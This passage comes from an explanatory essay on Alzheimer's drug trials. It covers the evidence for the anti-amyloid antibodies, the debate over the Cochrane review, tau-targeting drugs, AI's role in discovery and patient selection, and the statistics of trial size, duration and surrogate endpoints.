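Donanemab did slightly better in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, which enrolled 1,736 people at 277 sites in eight countries for 76 weeks. The trial's main endpoint was a combined score for thinking and daily function, from 144 (best) to 0 (worst). *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* gives the results by patients' tau level at the start. Those with low or medium tau lost 6.02 points on donanemab and 9.27 on placebo, which is 35% less decline. With high-tau patients included, the losses were 10.19 and 13.11 points, or 22% less decline. Patients with high tau therefore got worse faster and benefited proportionally less, as one would expect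 if the drug works best early.

The drug removed most of the plaque, but about two-thirds or more of the decline continued. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that amyloid fell by 88 centiloids and that 80% of patients ended below 24, the level the researchers counted as cleared.

Schneider-Joseph's explanation is that tau no longer needs amyloid once it has begun to spread. The donanemab scans support this, because tau changed no less in treated patients than in untreated ones. But part of his argument that amyloid causes tau is that drugs that clear amyloid reduce tau, and donanemab did not reduce it on these scans.

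In CLARITY AD, lecanemab worked less well in people with ApoE4, and those with two copies of the gene variant declined faster on the drug than on placebo, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. This is awkward for the amyloid hypothesis, because if ApoE4 raises the risk by letting amyloid build up, these patients might be expected to benefit most. But carriers also have more brain swelling, which may cancel out some of the benefit, and the group with two copies was small enough that chance could have played a part.

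### Whether half a point matters

Some doctors think the benefit is too small to justify the drugs. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* argues that the gains fall below the smallest difference that matters to a patient.

Schneider-Joseph thinks the comparison with an 18-point scale is misleading. Patients in these trials lose only about 1.5 points in 18 months, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely could show a benefit of only about 1.5 points. If doctors required a benefit of one full point, a drug in CLARITY AD would have had to slow decline by 60% to pass. That is a reasonable requirement for a treatment with these risks, but a drug could fail it and still be acting on the cause of the disease.

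If patients decline steadily, those on lecanemab took 18 months to get as bad as the placebo group was after about 13, a delay of about five months. The drug's value depends on whether that delay keeps growing. If lecanemab slows the disease by 27% for as long as people take it, each stage lasts about 37% longer, which could mean years of delay. The critics have the better case if the delay stays at five months.

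Schneider-Joseph reads the early follow-up data as showing that the benefit lasts. Van Dyck, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Lecanemab Clarity AD Open‐Label Extension in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, followed patients for up to 48 months, but by then everyone was taking lecanemab, so the researchers had to compare these patients with similar people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, an observational study. People who stay in a drug trial for four years may be healthier or better supported than those in an observational study, and matching can correct for only some of that difference.

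The most negative assessment came in April 2026 from Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants and found that the antibodies make little or no difference to memory, thinking or the severity of dementia after 18 months. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people treated, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that research should move to other targets. Drug companies had paid for all 17 trials, so any funding bias would probably have favoured the drugs.

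The review angered Alzheimer's researchers, whose complaints about its method Hoffman describes in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer's drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*. By Applied Clinical Trials' count, 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. If two of 17 equally sized trials found a benefit of half a point and the rest found none, the average benefit would be 0.06 points, which would not be accurate for either group of drugs.

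This is a good objection to using the review as a guide to lecanemab or donanemab. It also applies to the reviewers' broader claim that successfully removing amyloid doesn't help, because several of the pooled drugs removed little of it. But taking out the failed drugs would not settle the argument, because lecanemab's benefit would still be 0.45 points, which the reviewers could still call trivial.

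### Treating people before they have symptoms

If current patients get the drugs too late, researchers should treat people earlier, and two completed trials tried to. In the A4 study, 1,169 older people with raised amyloid and normal cognition received solanezumab or a placebo every four weeks for 240 weeks, more than four and a half years. *Pre-Randomization Predictors of Study Discontinuation* reports 67 sites in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. The drug did not slow cognitive decline. But solanezumab binds mainly to loose amyloid molecules, not to plaques, and amyloid in the treated group kept rising throughout the trial. The trial took years to show that this antibody doesn't work, and it left open whether clearing plaques early would slow decline.

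The DIAN-TU trial enrolled people from families with the rare inherited form of Alzheimer's. Among those who carried a mutation, 52 received gantenerumab, 52 solanezumab and 40 a placebo, for four to seven years. Neither drug slowed cognitive decline. Participants without symptoms hardly declined in any group, so the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit in them. Many of those with symptoms got worse before they reached the full dose.

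Gantenerumab had reduced plaques, however, so the researchers offered participants higher doses in an extension of the trial. In *Delaying symptom onset in Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer's Disease*, Bateman, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether long treatment delayed symptoms. Among the 22 people who had started without symptoms and taken the drug longest, they estimated that the risk of decline was about half that of an untreated comparison group. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that early treatment can delay the disease, but the group was small, the extension had no placebo group, and the confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the risk to no reduction.

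Schneider-Joseph predicts that by about 2037 a drug that acts only on amyloid will slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomised trial. He is most hopeful about an antibody that clears plaques as well as lecanemab, crosses easily into the brain, and is given at least ten years earlier than treatment starts now. He will consider himself wrong if a trial clears amyloid thoroughly and safely before symptoms begin but slows decline by far less than 75%. Results from one such trial could come in 2027.

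Schneider-Joseph and Cochrane's reviewers had access to much the same evidence and came to opposite conclusions. More intelligence might help people interpret that evidence better, but only a trial can show what happens when a drug clears plaques thoroughly before tau has spread.

### Drugs aimed elsewhere

In 2025 the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide failed as a treatment for Alzheimer's. Health records had shown that people taking drugs of this class were less likely to develop dementia, so its maker, Novo Nordisk, ran two Phase 3 trials in early disease. Being Patient's *Trials Update May 2026* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part and that the drug did not slow cognitive decline, regardless of patients' sex, age or diabetes status. CTAD (2026), the annual conference on Alzheimer's trials, reported modest changes in some biomarkers.

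Semaglutide might still prevent dementia in people who don't yet have it, since the records were mostly of such people. People who get these drugs may also differ in some other way that protects them. AI can search far more records than epidemiologists can and will find many more associations of this kind. The semaglutide association had looked strong enough to justify two large trials.

Tau is the most obvious alternative to amyloid, because nerve cells die where tau tangles form. Johnson & Johnson tested posdinemab, an antibody against tau, in a Phase 2 trial of 520 people with early Alzheimer's. The drug slowed neither cognitive decline nor the spread of tau, and the company stopped developing it, according to Being Patient's *Next-Generation Alzheimer's Drugs Show Mixed Results at AAIC*.

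Antibodies mostly catch tau outside cells. Diranersen, from Biogen, acts earlier. It is a short strand of genetic material that stops cells from making tau, and doctors inject it into the spinal fluid. In July 2026 Biogen presented results from CELIA, a Phase 2 trial of 416 people with early Alzheimer's. Meglio (2026), in *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints*, gives the differences from placebo after 18 months:

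| Dose | Patients | Less decline on CDR-SB | Less decline on a thinking test (ADAS-Cog13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every 24 weeks | 60 | 0.54 points (26%) | 42% |
| 115 mg every 24 weeks | 115 | 0.28 points (14%) | 32% |
| 115 mg every 12 weeks | 116 | 0.18 points (9%) | 29% |

The trial mainly tested whether higher doses would work better. They did not, so it missed its primary endpoint. Tau in the spinal fluid fell by 50 to 65% at every dose. Perhaps the lowest dose already removes enough tau and higher ones add only side effects, which is roughly Biogen's view. Serious adverse events were most common at the highest dose. But the best result also came from the smallest group, where chance can affect the result most. If scores varied as much between patients as they did in CLARITY AD, the confidence interval for the 0.54-point difference would run from about −0.2 to 1.3. The drug also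 made no difference on a separate scale of daily activities at any dose.

In November Biogen reported that the gap on the CDR-SB had grown to 1.09 points, or 38%, after two years on the 60 mg dose. By then the trial was no longer blinded. Hanul Bhandari, a neurologist quoted in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), points out that people in the comparison group had started on placebo, but some had since received a dose of the drug. That would tend to shrink the gap. But patients who knew they were on the drug might have rated themselves as better, which would widen it. Phase 3 will have to test whether the gap is real.

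A tau drug that helps people who already have symptoms would not need a trial in healthy people, so it could bring a cure sooner. Phillipa Salter, an analyst quoted in Clinical Trials Arena's *Biogen stock drops after unveiling tau targeting ASO data* (2026), says the 18-month benefit of Biogen's tau drug looks similar to that of the amyloid antibodies, and she expects interest to turn to combining the two. The Alzheimer's Association also expects effective treatment to combine several drugs. If their effects multiplied, two drugs that each slowed decline by 30% would together slow it by 51%, and it would take seven such drugs to slow it by more than 90%. A cure by combination therefore needs at least one drug that works much better than any now available.

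### What the 99.6% failure rate counted

Writers who think the biology is hopeless often quote a 99.6% failure rate for Alzheimer's drugs. It comes from a 2014 count by Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, in which one compound out of 230 won approval. That compound was memantine, which only treats symptoms.

The figure is accurate for its period, but it is a poor estimate of the odds today because it predates lecanemab and donanemab. Some of the early trials enrolled people who turned out to have no amyloid in their brains, because doctors could not yet check for it routinely. The figure also counts every compound as a separate attempt, although many were variations on a few ideas. Most drugs fail in every field, but Alzheimer's drugs in those years succeeded only about one-fifteenth as often as the average drug does now.

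A failure rate also doesn't show why drugs fail. An antibody that leaves plaques in place fails because of a flaw in the antibody, which better design could fix. AI might have prevented some of the four early Phase 3 failures. Semaglutide failed too, but nobody has identified a flaw in the molecule that better design could fix.

### What AI has added to the biology

The best-known Alzheimer's discovery that used AI concerns the gene PHGDH. Sheng Zhong's group at the University of California San Diego published it in *Cell* in April 2025, and the university's *AI Helps Unravel a Cause of Alzheimer's Disease* describes how the group made it.

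The group had already found, without this use of AI, that PHGDH might serve as a blood marker for Alzheimer's, and that the disease was more advanced in patients whose brains made more of its protein. In mice and in human brain organoids, lowering levels of the protein slowed the disease and raising them made it worse. The scientists could not explain why. The protein was known only as an enzyme that helps cells make serine, an amino acid, and every experiment to link this role to Alzheimer's failed.

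Another project in the same laboratory showed that brain cells in Alzheimer's lose control over which genes they switch on and off. The scientists wondered whether PHGDH was involved and used AI to model the protein's three-dimensional shape. Part of it closely resembled the piece that some other proteins use to attach to DNA. Comparing the proteins' sequences of building blocks would have missed this, because only the shapes were similar. Laboratory tests then showed that PHGDH switches on two genes, which upsets the balance of gene activity and leads to early signs of the disease.

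Chemists already had a possible drug, NCT-503, that enters the brain and barely affects serine production. AI modelling also showed how it could fit into a pocket in the part of the protein that attaches to DNA. In two kinds of mice, NCT-503 slowed the disease and improved scores on tests of memory and anxiety.

AI supplied one essential clue and some help with the drug, while people chose the question and did the experiments that showed cause and effect. Zhong says the discovery "really demanded modern AI", which is plausible, since the group had been stuck. The help was useful but well short of the virtual biologist Amodei has in mind. AI has advanced a great deal since the work was done, and a 2026 system might have proposed the DNA idea itself, though someone would still have had to alter the gene in mice.

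The evidence that PHGDH matters in people is much weaker than the evidence for amyloid. It consists of a correlation in patients and experiments in mice and organoids. There is no natural genetic condition, comparable to Down syndrome for amyloid, that shows what happens when the PHGDH gene is altered in people. The mice also carried mutations like those that cause the rare inherited disease, whereas PHGDH is supposed to explain the common one. The group acknowledges this and says no perfect animal model exists.

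The amyloid debate applies to PHGDH too. The group thinks the gene acts by promoting amyloid, and hopes that blocking it would prevent plaques from forming. A drug against it would then be another way of lowering amyloid, and might also have to be given many years before symptoms start.

Amyloid had the best genetic evidence of any target in the field, but lecanemab was not approved until 31 years after the 1992 hypothesis. Companies began testing antibodies in people only in 2005. Better tools could have shortened the laboratory work, but only trials in patients could show whether the antibodies helped. Zhong's group still has to improve NCT-503 and complete the safety studies that the FDA requires before a first human trial. At the typical pace, the first good evidence on whether PHGDH matters in patients would come at the end of Phase 2, about three and a half years after that trial began.

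## Would a much better drug need a much shorter trial?

Amodei and Teslo disagree about whether a much better drug would make trials much faster. Statistics can settle part of this. A trial could show that a drug stops Alzheimer's in people who already have symptoms with a few dozen patients, or within months if a few hundred took part. A drug that prevented the disease in healthy people would still need a trial lasting years, and being more effective would not make a drug's rare side effects easier to find.

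### How many patients a trial needs

Early Alzheimer's moves at very different speeds in different people. On the CDR-SB, some patients worsen by four points in 18 months and others not at all. A group's average therefore depends partly on who happens to be in it, and a trial needs enough people for this luck to even out. The standard formula for the number is:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and Δ (delta) is the true difference the drug makes between the groups' averages. The spread, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of patients' changes in score, roughly how far a typical patient's change is from the average. The two z values reflect how sure the researchers want to be. With z₁ at 1.96, a drug with no effect produces a statistically significant difference 5% of the time. With z₂ at 1.28, a drug that causes a difference of Δ produces a significant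 one 90% of the time, which statisticians call 90% power.

The formula comes from the uncertainty in averages. With n people in each group, the observed difference typically misses the true one by σ√(2/n), the standard error. To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. It falls below the true difference about half the time, so a 90% chance of success requires a true difference another 1.28 standard errors larger. The true difference, Δ, must therefore equal (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula. Because Δ is squared, a drug with twice the benefit needs a quarter of the patients.

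CLARITY AD, the Phase 3 trial of lecanemab, gives realistic numbers. Patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points on average in 18 months. The confidence interval in *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* runs 0.22 points either side of the drug's estimated benefit, so the standard error was about 0.11. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* lists 859 patients on the drug and 875 on placebo, which makes the spread about 2.3 points.

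| How much the drug slows decline | Difference after 18 months | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (as lecanemab did) | 0.45 points | about 550 |
| 50% | 0.83 points | about 160 |
| 100% (decline stops) | 1.66 points | about 40 |

These figures assume that everyone finishes the trial and that the drug does not change the spread. About 17% of CLARITY AD's patients left early, so a company that wanted 550 finishers in each group would have to enrol about 660. The rate of decline on placebo also varies, and Eisai, which makes lecanemab, put the usual range at 1.5 to 2 points over 18 months in a briefing for the FDA's advisers. A trial of a drug that stopped decline would need 50 people per group at the lower rate and 28 at the higher one. Whichever figures one uses, detecting lecanemab's benefit takes about fourteen times as many patients as detecting a complete stop in decline.

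Forty people per group would show that such a drug works, but not that it is a cure. Even if the observed difference were exactly 1.66 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the drug might be slowing decline by 40% or making patients better. Researchers would need about 650 people in each group to tell a drug that stops decline from one that slows it by 75%, which is more than they need to detect lecanemab's modest benefit.

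### How short the trial could be

Suppose a drug stops decline on the first day, and untreated patients worsen steadily. The earlier researchers measure the difference between the groups, the smaller it is, so a shorter trial needs more people. How many more depends on the spread, which is probably smaller early on because patients who start out alike differ more over time. The table gives the number needed per group if the spread is 2.3 points throughout, and if its square, σ², instead grows in proportion to time.

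| Length of treatment | Difference between groups | People per group, constant spread | People per group, growing spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.66 points | 40 | 40 |
| 12 months | 1.11 points | 90 | 60 |
| 6 months | 0.55 points | 360 | 120 |
| 3 months | 0.28 points | 1,450 | 240 |

CLARITY AD suggests that the smaller numbers are closer to the truth. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2025), reports that lecanemab's benefit was already statistically significant at six months. If the benefit had grown steadily, it would have been about 0.15 points by then, too small to be significant with a spread of 2.3. So either the spread was smaller at that stage or the drug helped more at the start.

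A six-month trial with a few hundred patients is therefore realistic for a drug this good, if it starts working immediately. If it takes six months to start working, the trial needs to be about six months longer. Lecanemab lowered amyloid measurably within three months, but the clinical difference from placebo was still growing at 18 months.

In a short trial, researchers could also mistake relief of symptoms for a halt to the disease. Donepezil improves thinking for a while without slowing the underlying damage, and a stronger drug of that kind could produce a clear difference between treated and untreated patients within six months. That difference would then stay the same, whereas the difference produced by a drug that acts on the disease should keep growing. In CLARITY AD it grew at every later measurement, but nobody could have known that from the first six months. Researchers would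 therefore have to keep following patients after the drug had proved useful, though patients might be able to get the drug in the meantime.

### Drugs that finished early

Dattani and Trefethen give two examples of drugs so effective that researchers needed much less testing to show that they worked. One is imatinib, which treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer driven by a single abnormal protein. The FDA approved it before Phase 3 had finished. The other is azidothymidine (AZT), the first drug for HIV. In its Phase 2 trial, 19 patients died on placebo and one on AZT, and the researchers stopped the trial early. If AZT had done nothing and the two groups were the same size, a split at least that favourable to AZT would occur in about one in 50,000 trials.

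AZT's benefit showed quickly because untreated patients were dying quickly, and blood tests can show within weeks whether a leukaemia drug is working. An untreated patient with early Alzheimer's worsens by only about a tenth of a point a month, on a scale whose smallest step is half a point. An Alzheimer's drug as good as imatinib could therefore still take longer to prove.

A company that doesn't know whether its drug is exceptional can plan a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit and have an independent committee check the results partway through. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early when the effect is overwhelming, though she does not regard this as a general solution to long development times. Early checks need a stricter standard because each extra check raises the risk of a false positive. If the accepted risk at an early check were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in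 20, a trial of a drug that stopped decline would need about 80 patients per group to finish. A trial the size of CLARITY AD would reach that number long before its last patient finished.

Lecanemab's history shows how much a weak effect can delay a drug. Its Phase 2 trial treated 854 people, and the researchers planned to judge the drug after 12 months. They wanted at least an 80% probability that the best dose slowed decline by a quarter or more, but the probability was 64%. After 18 months the estimated slowing was 27 to 30%, which Phase 3 later confirmed. The Phase 2 trial lasted from December 2012 to July 2018, and Phase 3 began the following March. Amodei blames this sort of delay on drugs that barely work, and here he has a good point.

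A reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press argued that nobody would need 15 years of studies if a drug made every patient perfectly healthy within a few months. For proving benefit, the sample-size formula supports this. Patients in CLARITY AD started at about 3.2 points, so a drug that returned them all to zero would produce a difference from placebo of nearly 4 points in six months. Fewer than ten people per group would be enough to detect it. But such a drug would have to reverse existing damage, so the quickest trials would be for the kind of drug that Amodei considers hardest to make.

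### Why prevention trials stay long

Even a preventive drug that stopped Alzheimer's completely could take years to show a benefit, because memory and thinking scores usually stay normal for more than a decade after an amyloid scan turns positive. For most of that time, people on the drug would score much the same as people on a placebo. This problem arose in the DIAN-TU trial among participants who had no symptoms.

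Larger trials can only partly make up for this. Suppose the untreated people in a prevention trial worsen by a tenth as much as CLARITY AD's placebo group, or 0.17 points. With the same spread in scores, researchers would need 100 times as many people to detect a complete stop in decline, about 4,000 in each group. Healthy people's scores probably vary less, and half the spread would reduce the number to about 1,000.

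Osteoporosis suggests that good drug candidates can make trials more likely to succeed without making them short. Teslo points out that tests in rats without ovaries predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break a bone.

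Researchers can shorten a prevention trial by choosing people who are close to developing symptoms. But these people have had the disease for longer, and late treatment is one of the main explanations for the modest benefit of today's drugs. A trial that treats people early enough to give the drug its best chance of working will usually have to run longer.

### Rare harms take the same number of people

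Safety testing does not get easier as a drug gets better. If a drug seriously harms 1 person in 1,000, each person who takes it has a 99.9% chance of escaping that harm. The chance that n people all escape is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So if 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has the harm, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. As a shortcut, they can divide 3 by the number of people treated to estimate this upper limit.

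Forty treated patients would be enough to show that a drug stops decline. If none of them had a particular side effect, the shortcut would put the upper limit on its true rate at 7.5%, so the trial could miss a harm that affects one patient in 20. Lecanemab caused brain swelling with symptoms in 2.8% of patients, and there would be nearly a one-in-three chance that none of 40 patients had it.

Even 3,000 is optimistic, because it applies to harms that almost never happen without the drug. Strokes and brain bleeds are common in old age, so researchers have to compare their rates between groups. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 31,000 people in each group.

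These numbers matter most for prevention. If 10 million healthy people took a pill that seriously harmed 1 in 1,000, it would harm about 10,000 of them.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies with AI-discovered drugs will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of benefit. Statistically, a large effect in patients justifies a smaller trial, but a model's prediction of a large effect does not justify skipping the trial.

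### Choosing patients with AI

AI might also make trials smaller without a better drug, by helping researchers choose the patients. If researchers could choose patients likely to decline at similar rates, the spread would shrink, and a trial with a 20% smaller spread needs 36% fewer people. If they could choose patients whom the drug can still help, the difference between the groups would grow.

The Cambridge reanalysis of a finished trial, which reported a 46% benefit in one group of patients, is mostly an attempt at the latter. In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) reanalysed AMARANTH, a trial of lanabecestat, which blocks an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid. The trial enrolled about 2,200 patients, according to *Turning failure into success*, and its sponsors stopped it early because it had almost no chance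 of showing a benefit. Lanabecestat had lowered amyloid without slowing cognitive decline.

The Cambridge team had trained a model on 256 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to distinguish those who stayed stable from those who declined. It did this with 91% accuracy, using amyloid scans, the density of brain tissue in regions important for memory, and whether a person carried ApoE4. The team then ran the model on the AMARANTH patients' measurements from before treatment. It classed about a third as likely to progress slowly and nearly all the rest as likely to progress rapidly. The 46% benefit was on the CDR-SB, among patients in the slow group who took the higher dose for two years.

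This was the only clear cognitive benefit. The higher dose did not help the rapid group, and the lower dose helped neither group. In the slow group, the higher dose also appeared to reduce decline on a thinking test, the ADAS-Cog13, by 39%, but a difference that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.37). A useless drug would produce a CDR-SB difference at least as large as the one observed 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). But the team made four comparisons, two doses in two groups, and if the drug were useless, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 6%.

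The paper lists the ADAS-Cog13 as the trial's primary outcome and the CDR-SB as a secondary one. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (Welchman and Kourtzi, 2025) calls the CDR-SB the original primary endpoint, which makes the finding sound stronger. Zoe Kourtzi led the reanalysis, and Andrew Welchman works for Prodromic, a company that grew out of the research. They acknowledge that the analysis came after the fact and that researchers need to test the method in a new trial with groups defined before it starts. But the model was trained without the trial's results, so nobody could have tuned it to find a benefit.

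The University of Cambridge's *Discovering new systems to treat Alzheimer's disease* says the model's predictions are three times as accurate as standard clinical assessments. In this trial, though, the labels did not predict decline very well. Among patients on placebo, the slow group worsened by 2.21 points in two years and the rapid group by 2.74, and the paper found no significant difference in how fast they declined. The slow group had less amyloid and better scores at the start, so the model may mainly have picked out people at an earlier stage. That would fit the theory that amyloid drugs work best early in the disease.

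Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a new trial would need 82 slow-group patients on the drug and 82 on placebo, instead of 762 unselected patients in each arm. The formula gives 81 per arm if the drug's benefit is 0.51 times the spread, as it was in the reanalysis. But the 0.51 estimate comes from only about 46 patients per arm, judging by the paper's test results. Across its confidence interval, the number needed ranges from about 25 patients per arm to more than 2,000.

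The method would also reduce screening by less than it reduces the number of patients needed. Welchman and Kourtzi found that only 27 of every 100 people screened for major Alzheimer's trials enroll. If only a third of those 27 were in the slow group, researchers would have to screen about 1,800 people to find 164, compared with about 5,600 to find 1,524 unselected patients. Screening would therefore fall by two-thirds rather than nine-tenths. That would help a trial fill sooner, but patients would have to stay in it just as long, because the 46% figure comes from two years of treatment.

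### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a forecast of how a patient would have fared without the drug. Researchers train a model on placebo groups from past trials and on people in observational studies. They then give it a new patient's age, genes, scans and test scores from before treatment, and it predicts the patient's later scores.

The cautious way to use twins keeps a randomly chosen placebo group. The model can predict some of the differences between patients, and researchers can subtract those predicted differences from the results in both groups. If r is the correlation between the forecasts and what actually happens to untreated patients, the number of people needed falls by a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.5, a trial of a drug like lecanemab would need about 410 people per group instead of 550. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number by only 9%. By a rough calculation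 from the AMARANTH placebo group, the Cambridge model's two labels would reduce it by about 1%, though a model built to forecast scores should do better. Even if the forecasts are poor, the comparison stays fair because chance still decides who gets the drug.

The bolder way is to replace some or all of the placebo patients with forecasts. More volunteers would then get the drug, which could make a trial easier to fill. But any error in the forecasts would distort the result. Eisai's range for decline on placebo is 1.5 to 2 points in 18 months. A model trained on trials at one end of that range and used in a trial at the other would be wrong by half a point, slightly more than lecanemab's entire benefit.

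An error of half a point would matter much less for a drug that stopped decline, because the true difference would be more than three times as large. But a trial of that drug would need only about 40 people on placebo, so there would be few patients for the twins to replace.

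## Can a blood test, a scan or a simulation replace years of follow-up?

Alzheimer's trials are long mainly because memory scores fall slowly. If researchers could measure something in the first year that reliably predicted a patient's scores five or ten years later, even a trial in healthy people could be short. No marker of Alzheimer's is that reliable yet. Amyloid scans come closest, but only for drugs that clear amyloid, and the benefit the scans predict for people with symptoms falls well short of a cure.

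### What a marker has to do

A marker can track a disease closely and still be useless for judging drugs. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people have yellow fingers from heavy smoking. Twenty of them develop lung cancer, and so do 8 of the other 800. Yellow fingers are a good warning sign, because people who have them are ten times as likely to get cancer. But a soap that removed every stain would not prevent any of the 28 cancers.

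Real drugs have misled researchers in much the same way. In the 1990s a trial showed that fluoride made patients' bones denser without reducing fractures. Fluoride had changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an article from the Washington think tank IFP. Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%, but patients taking it in its Phase 3 trial had a death rate 58% higher than those on placebo. *The Virtual Cell Revolution*, a Contrary Research newsletter for investors, attributes this to a separate effect of the drug on the adrenal glands.

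So for a marker to be a valid surrogate endpoint, changing it must change the outcome, and by a predictable amount. Researchers check this by comparing whole trials. For each trial they work out how much the drug changed the marker and the outcome relative to placebo. Then they fit a line:

effect on the outcome = a + b × effect on the marker

With a perfect surrogate, the intercept a is zero, so a drug that does not change the marker has no effect on the outcome. The slope b is not zero, so a bigger change in the marker brings a bigger change in the outcome. Every trial also falls exactly on the line, so researchers would not need to measure the outcome.

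A marker does not have to be perfect for regulators to accept it. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, explain that the FDA can give a drug full approval if it improves a marker known to predict benefit. For serious diseases that lack good treatments, it can grant accelerated approval if the marker is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. It can then require the company to confirm the benefit in another trial.

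### The aducanumab approval

Aducanumab was the first Alzheimer's drug to win accelerated approval because it cleared plaques. Its makers had stopped both Phase 3 trials because success looked unlikely, then reanalysed the data and found a modest benefit in one of them. The FDA's outside advisers recommended against approval, and the FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug worked, according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. Some advisers resigned, and the US government declined to pay for the drug except in clinical trials.

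As a condition of approval, Biogen had to run a further trial, ENVISION, to show that patients benefited. In January 2024 it gave up both the drug and the trial, so ENVISION never checked the FDA's judgement. Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024) quotes the company's reasons, which were the time and money ENVISION would take and the progress the field was likely to make in the meantime. Biogen said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy.

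Using plaque clearance as a surrogate did not shorten aducanumab's trials, since both had ended before the FDA relied on it. It saved little time with lecanemab, which received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later. Lecanemab's Phase 2 trial had shown by July 2018 that the drug cleared plaques, so patients might have had it three or four years sooner if the FDA had been willing to approve it based on scans then. But they might also have had gantenerumab, which cleared plaques too and then failed both of its Phase 3 trials.

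### How well amyloid predicts decline

In *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) pooled 23 trials of seven antibodies, which gave them 39 comparisons between a drug and a placebo. They measured amyloid as the ratio of the scan's signal where plaques form to its signal in a reference region, and used the CDR-SB as the outcome.

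Their line has an intercept near zero (−0.03) and a slope of 1.41, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 2.21. If a drug lowers the ratio by 0.3 more than placebo does, the line predicts 0.45 points less decline, the same as lecanemab's benefit in Phase 3. The variance around the line is 0.02, so a trial's true result typically lies about 0.14 points from the prediction. Even if the line were exactly right, a drug with a predicted benefit of 0.45 points could easily deliver anything from about 0.2 to 0.7.

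By the same arithmetic, the scatter means that a drug needs to lower the ratio by about 0.18 before some benefit becomes very likely. The early antibodies that failed lowered it by 0.1 at most, according to Chen and colleagues, so their failures fit the line quite well.

The predictions are much less certain for any one drug. When Ren and colleagues used only lecanemab's trials, the interval for the slope ran from −1.48 to 5.54, so we cannot conclude from those trials alone that clearing more amyloid brings more benefit. Adding information from the other antibodies narrowed the interval to between 0.16 and 3.17. Even then, the relationship stayed uncertain for five of the seven drugs, including donanemab. The link was also weaker when benefit was measured on the ADAS-Cog, and the researchers found no good evidence of one on the MMSE, a short test of memory and thinking that only 13 of the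 trials reported.

Chen's team, led from Biogen, is more confident. It reports a correlation of 0.78 between how much amyloid the newer antibodies removed and how much patients benefited. The correlation rises to 0.84 without the high-dose group from aducanumab's failed trial. The team says this group happened to include a few patients who declined extremely fast, and that it received less of the drug than planned. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers found them after seeing the result, and leaving out the point that fits worst will raise almost any correlation.

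Comparing patients within a trial gives weaker evidence than comparing trials. In gantenerumab's trials, patients whose amyloid fell below the usual threshold declined more slowly than those whose amyloid stayed above it. But the patients who declined more slowly were also at an earlier stage of the disease, so they might have done better anyway.

The line also suggests a limit to how much clearing amyloid can help people who already have symptoms. Lecanemab lowered amyloid by 59 centiloids and reduced decline by 0.45 points over 18 months. If the benefit grew in proportion, removing 100 centiloids, a typical amount in Alzheimer's dementia, would reduce decline by about 0.76 points. Untreated patients lost 1.66 points in the same period, so more than half of the decline would remain. A cure for these patients would have to work in some other way, and an amyloid scan might not show whether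 it worked.

A surrogate would save the most time in prevention. In draft guidance from March 2024, the FDA said that biomarkers might serve as the main endpoint in people without symptoms, if it agrees to this for the drug in question. But Chen's team makes its case only for people with symptoms. Some of the best evidence about earlier treatment comes from a rare mutation found in Iceland. It lowers the production of amyloid fragments by about 40% from birth and makes Alzheimer's less likely, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. This is good evidence that a lifetime of less amyloid protects people, but a drug started at 60 might protect them much less.

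### What blood tests can do

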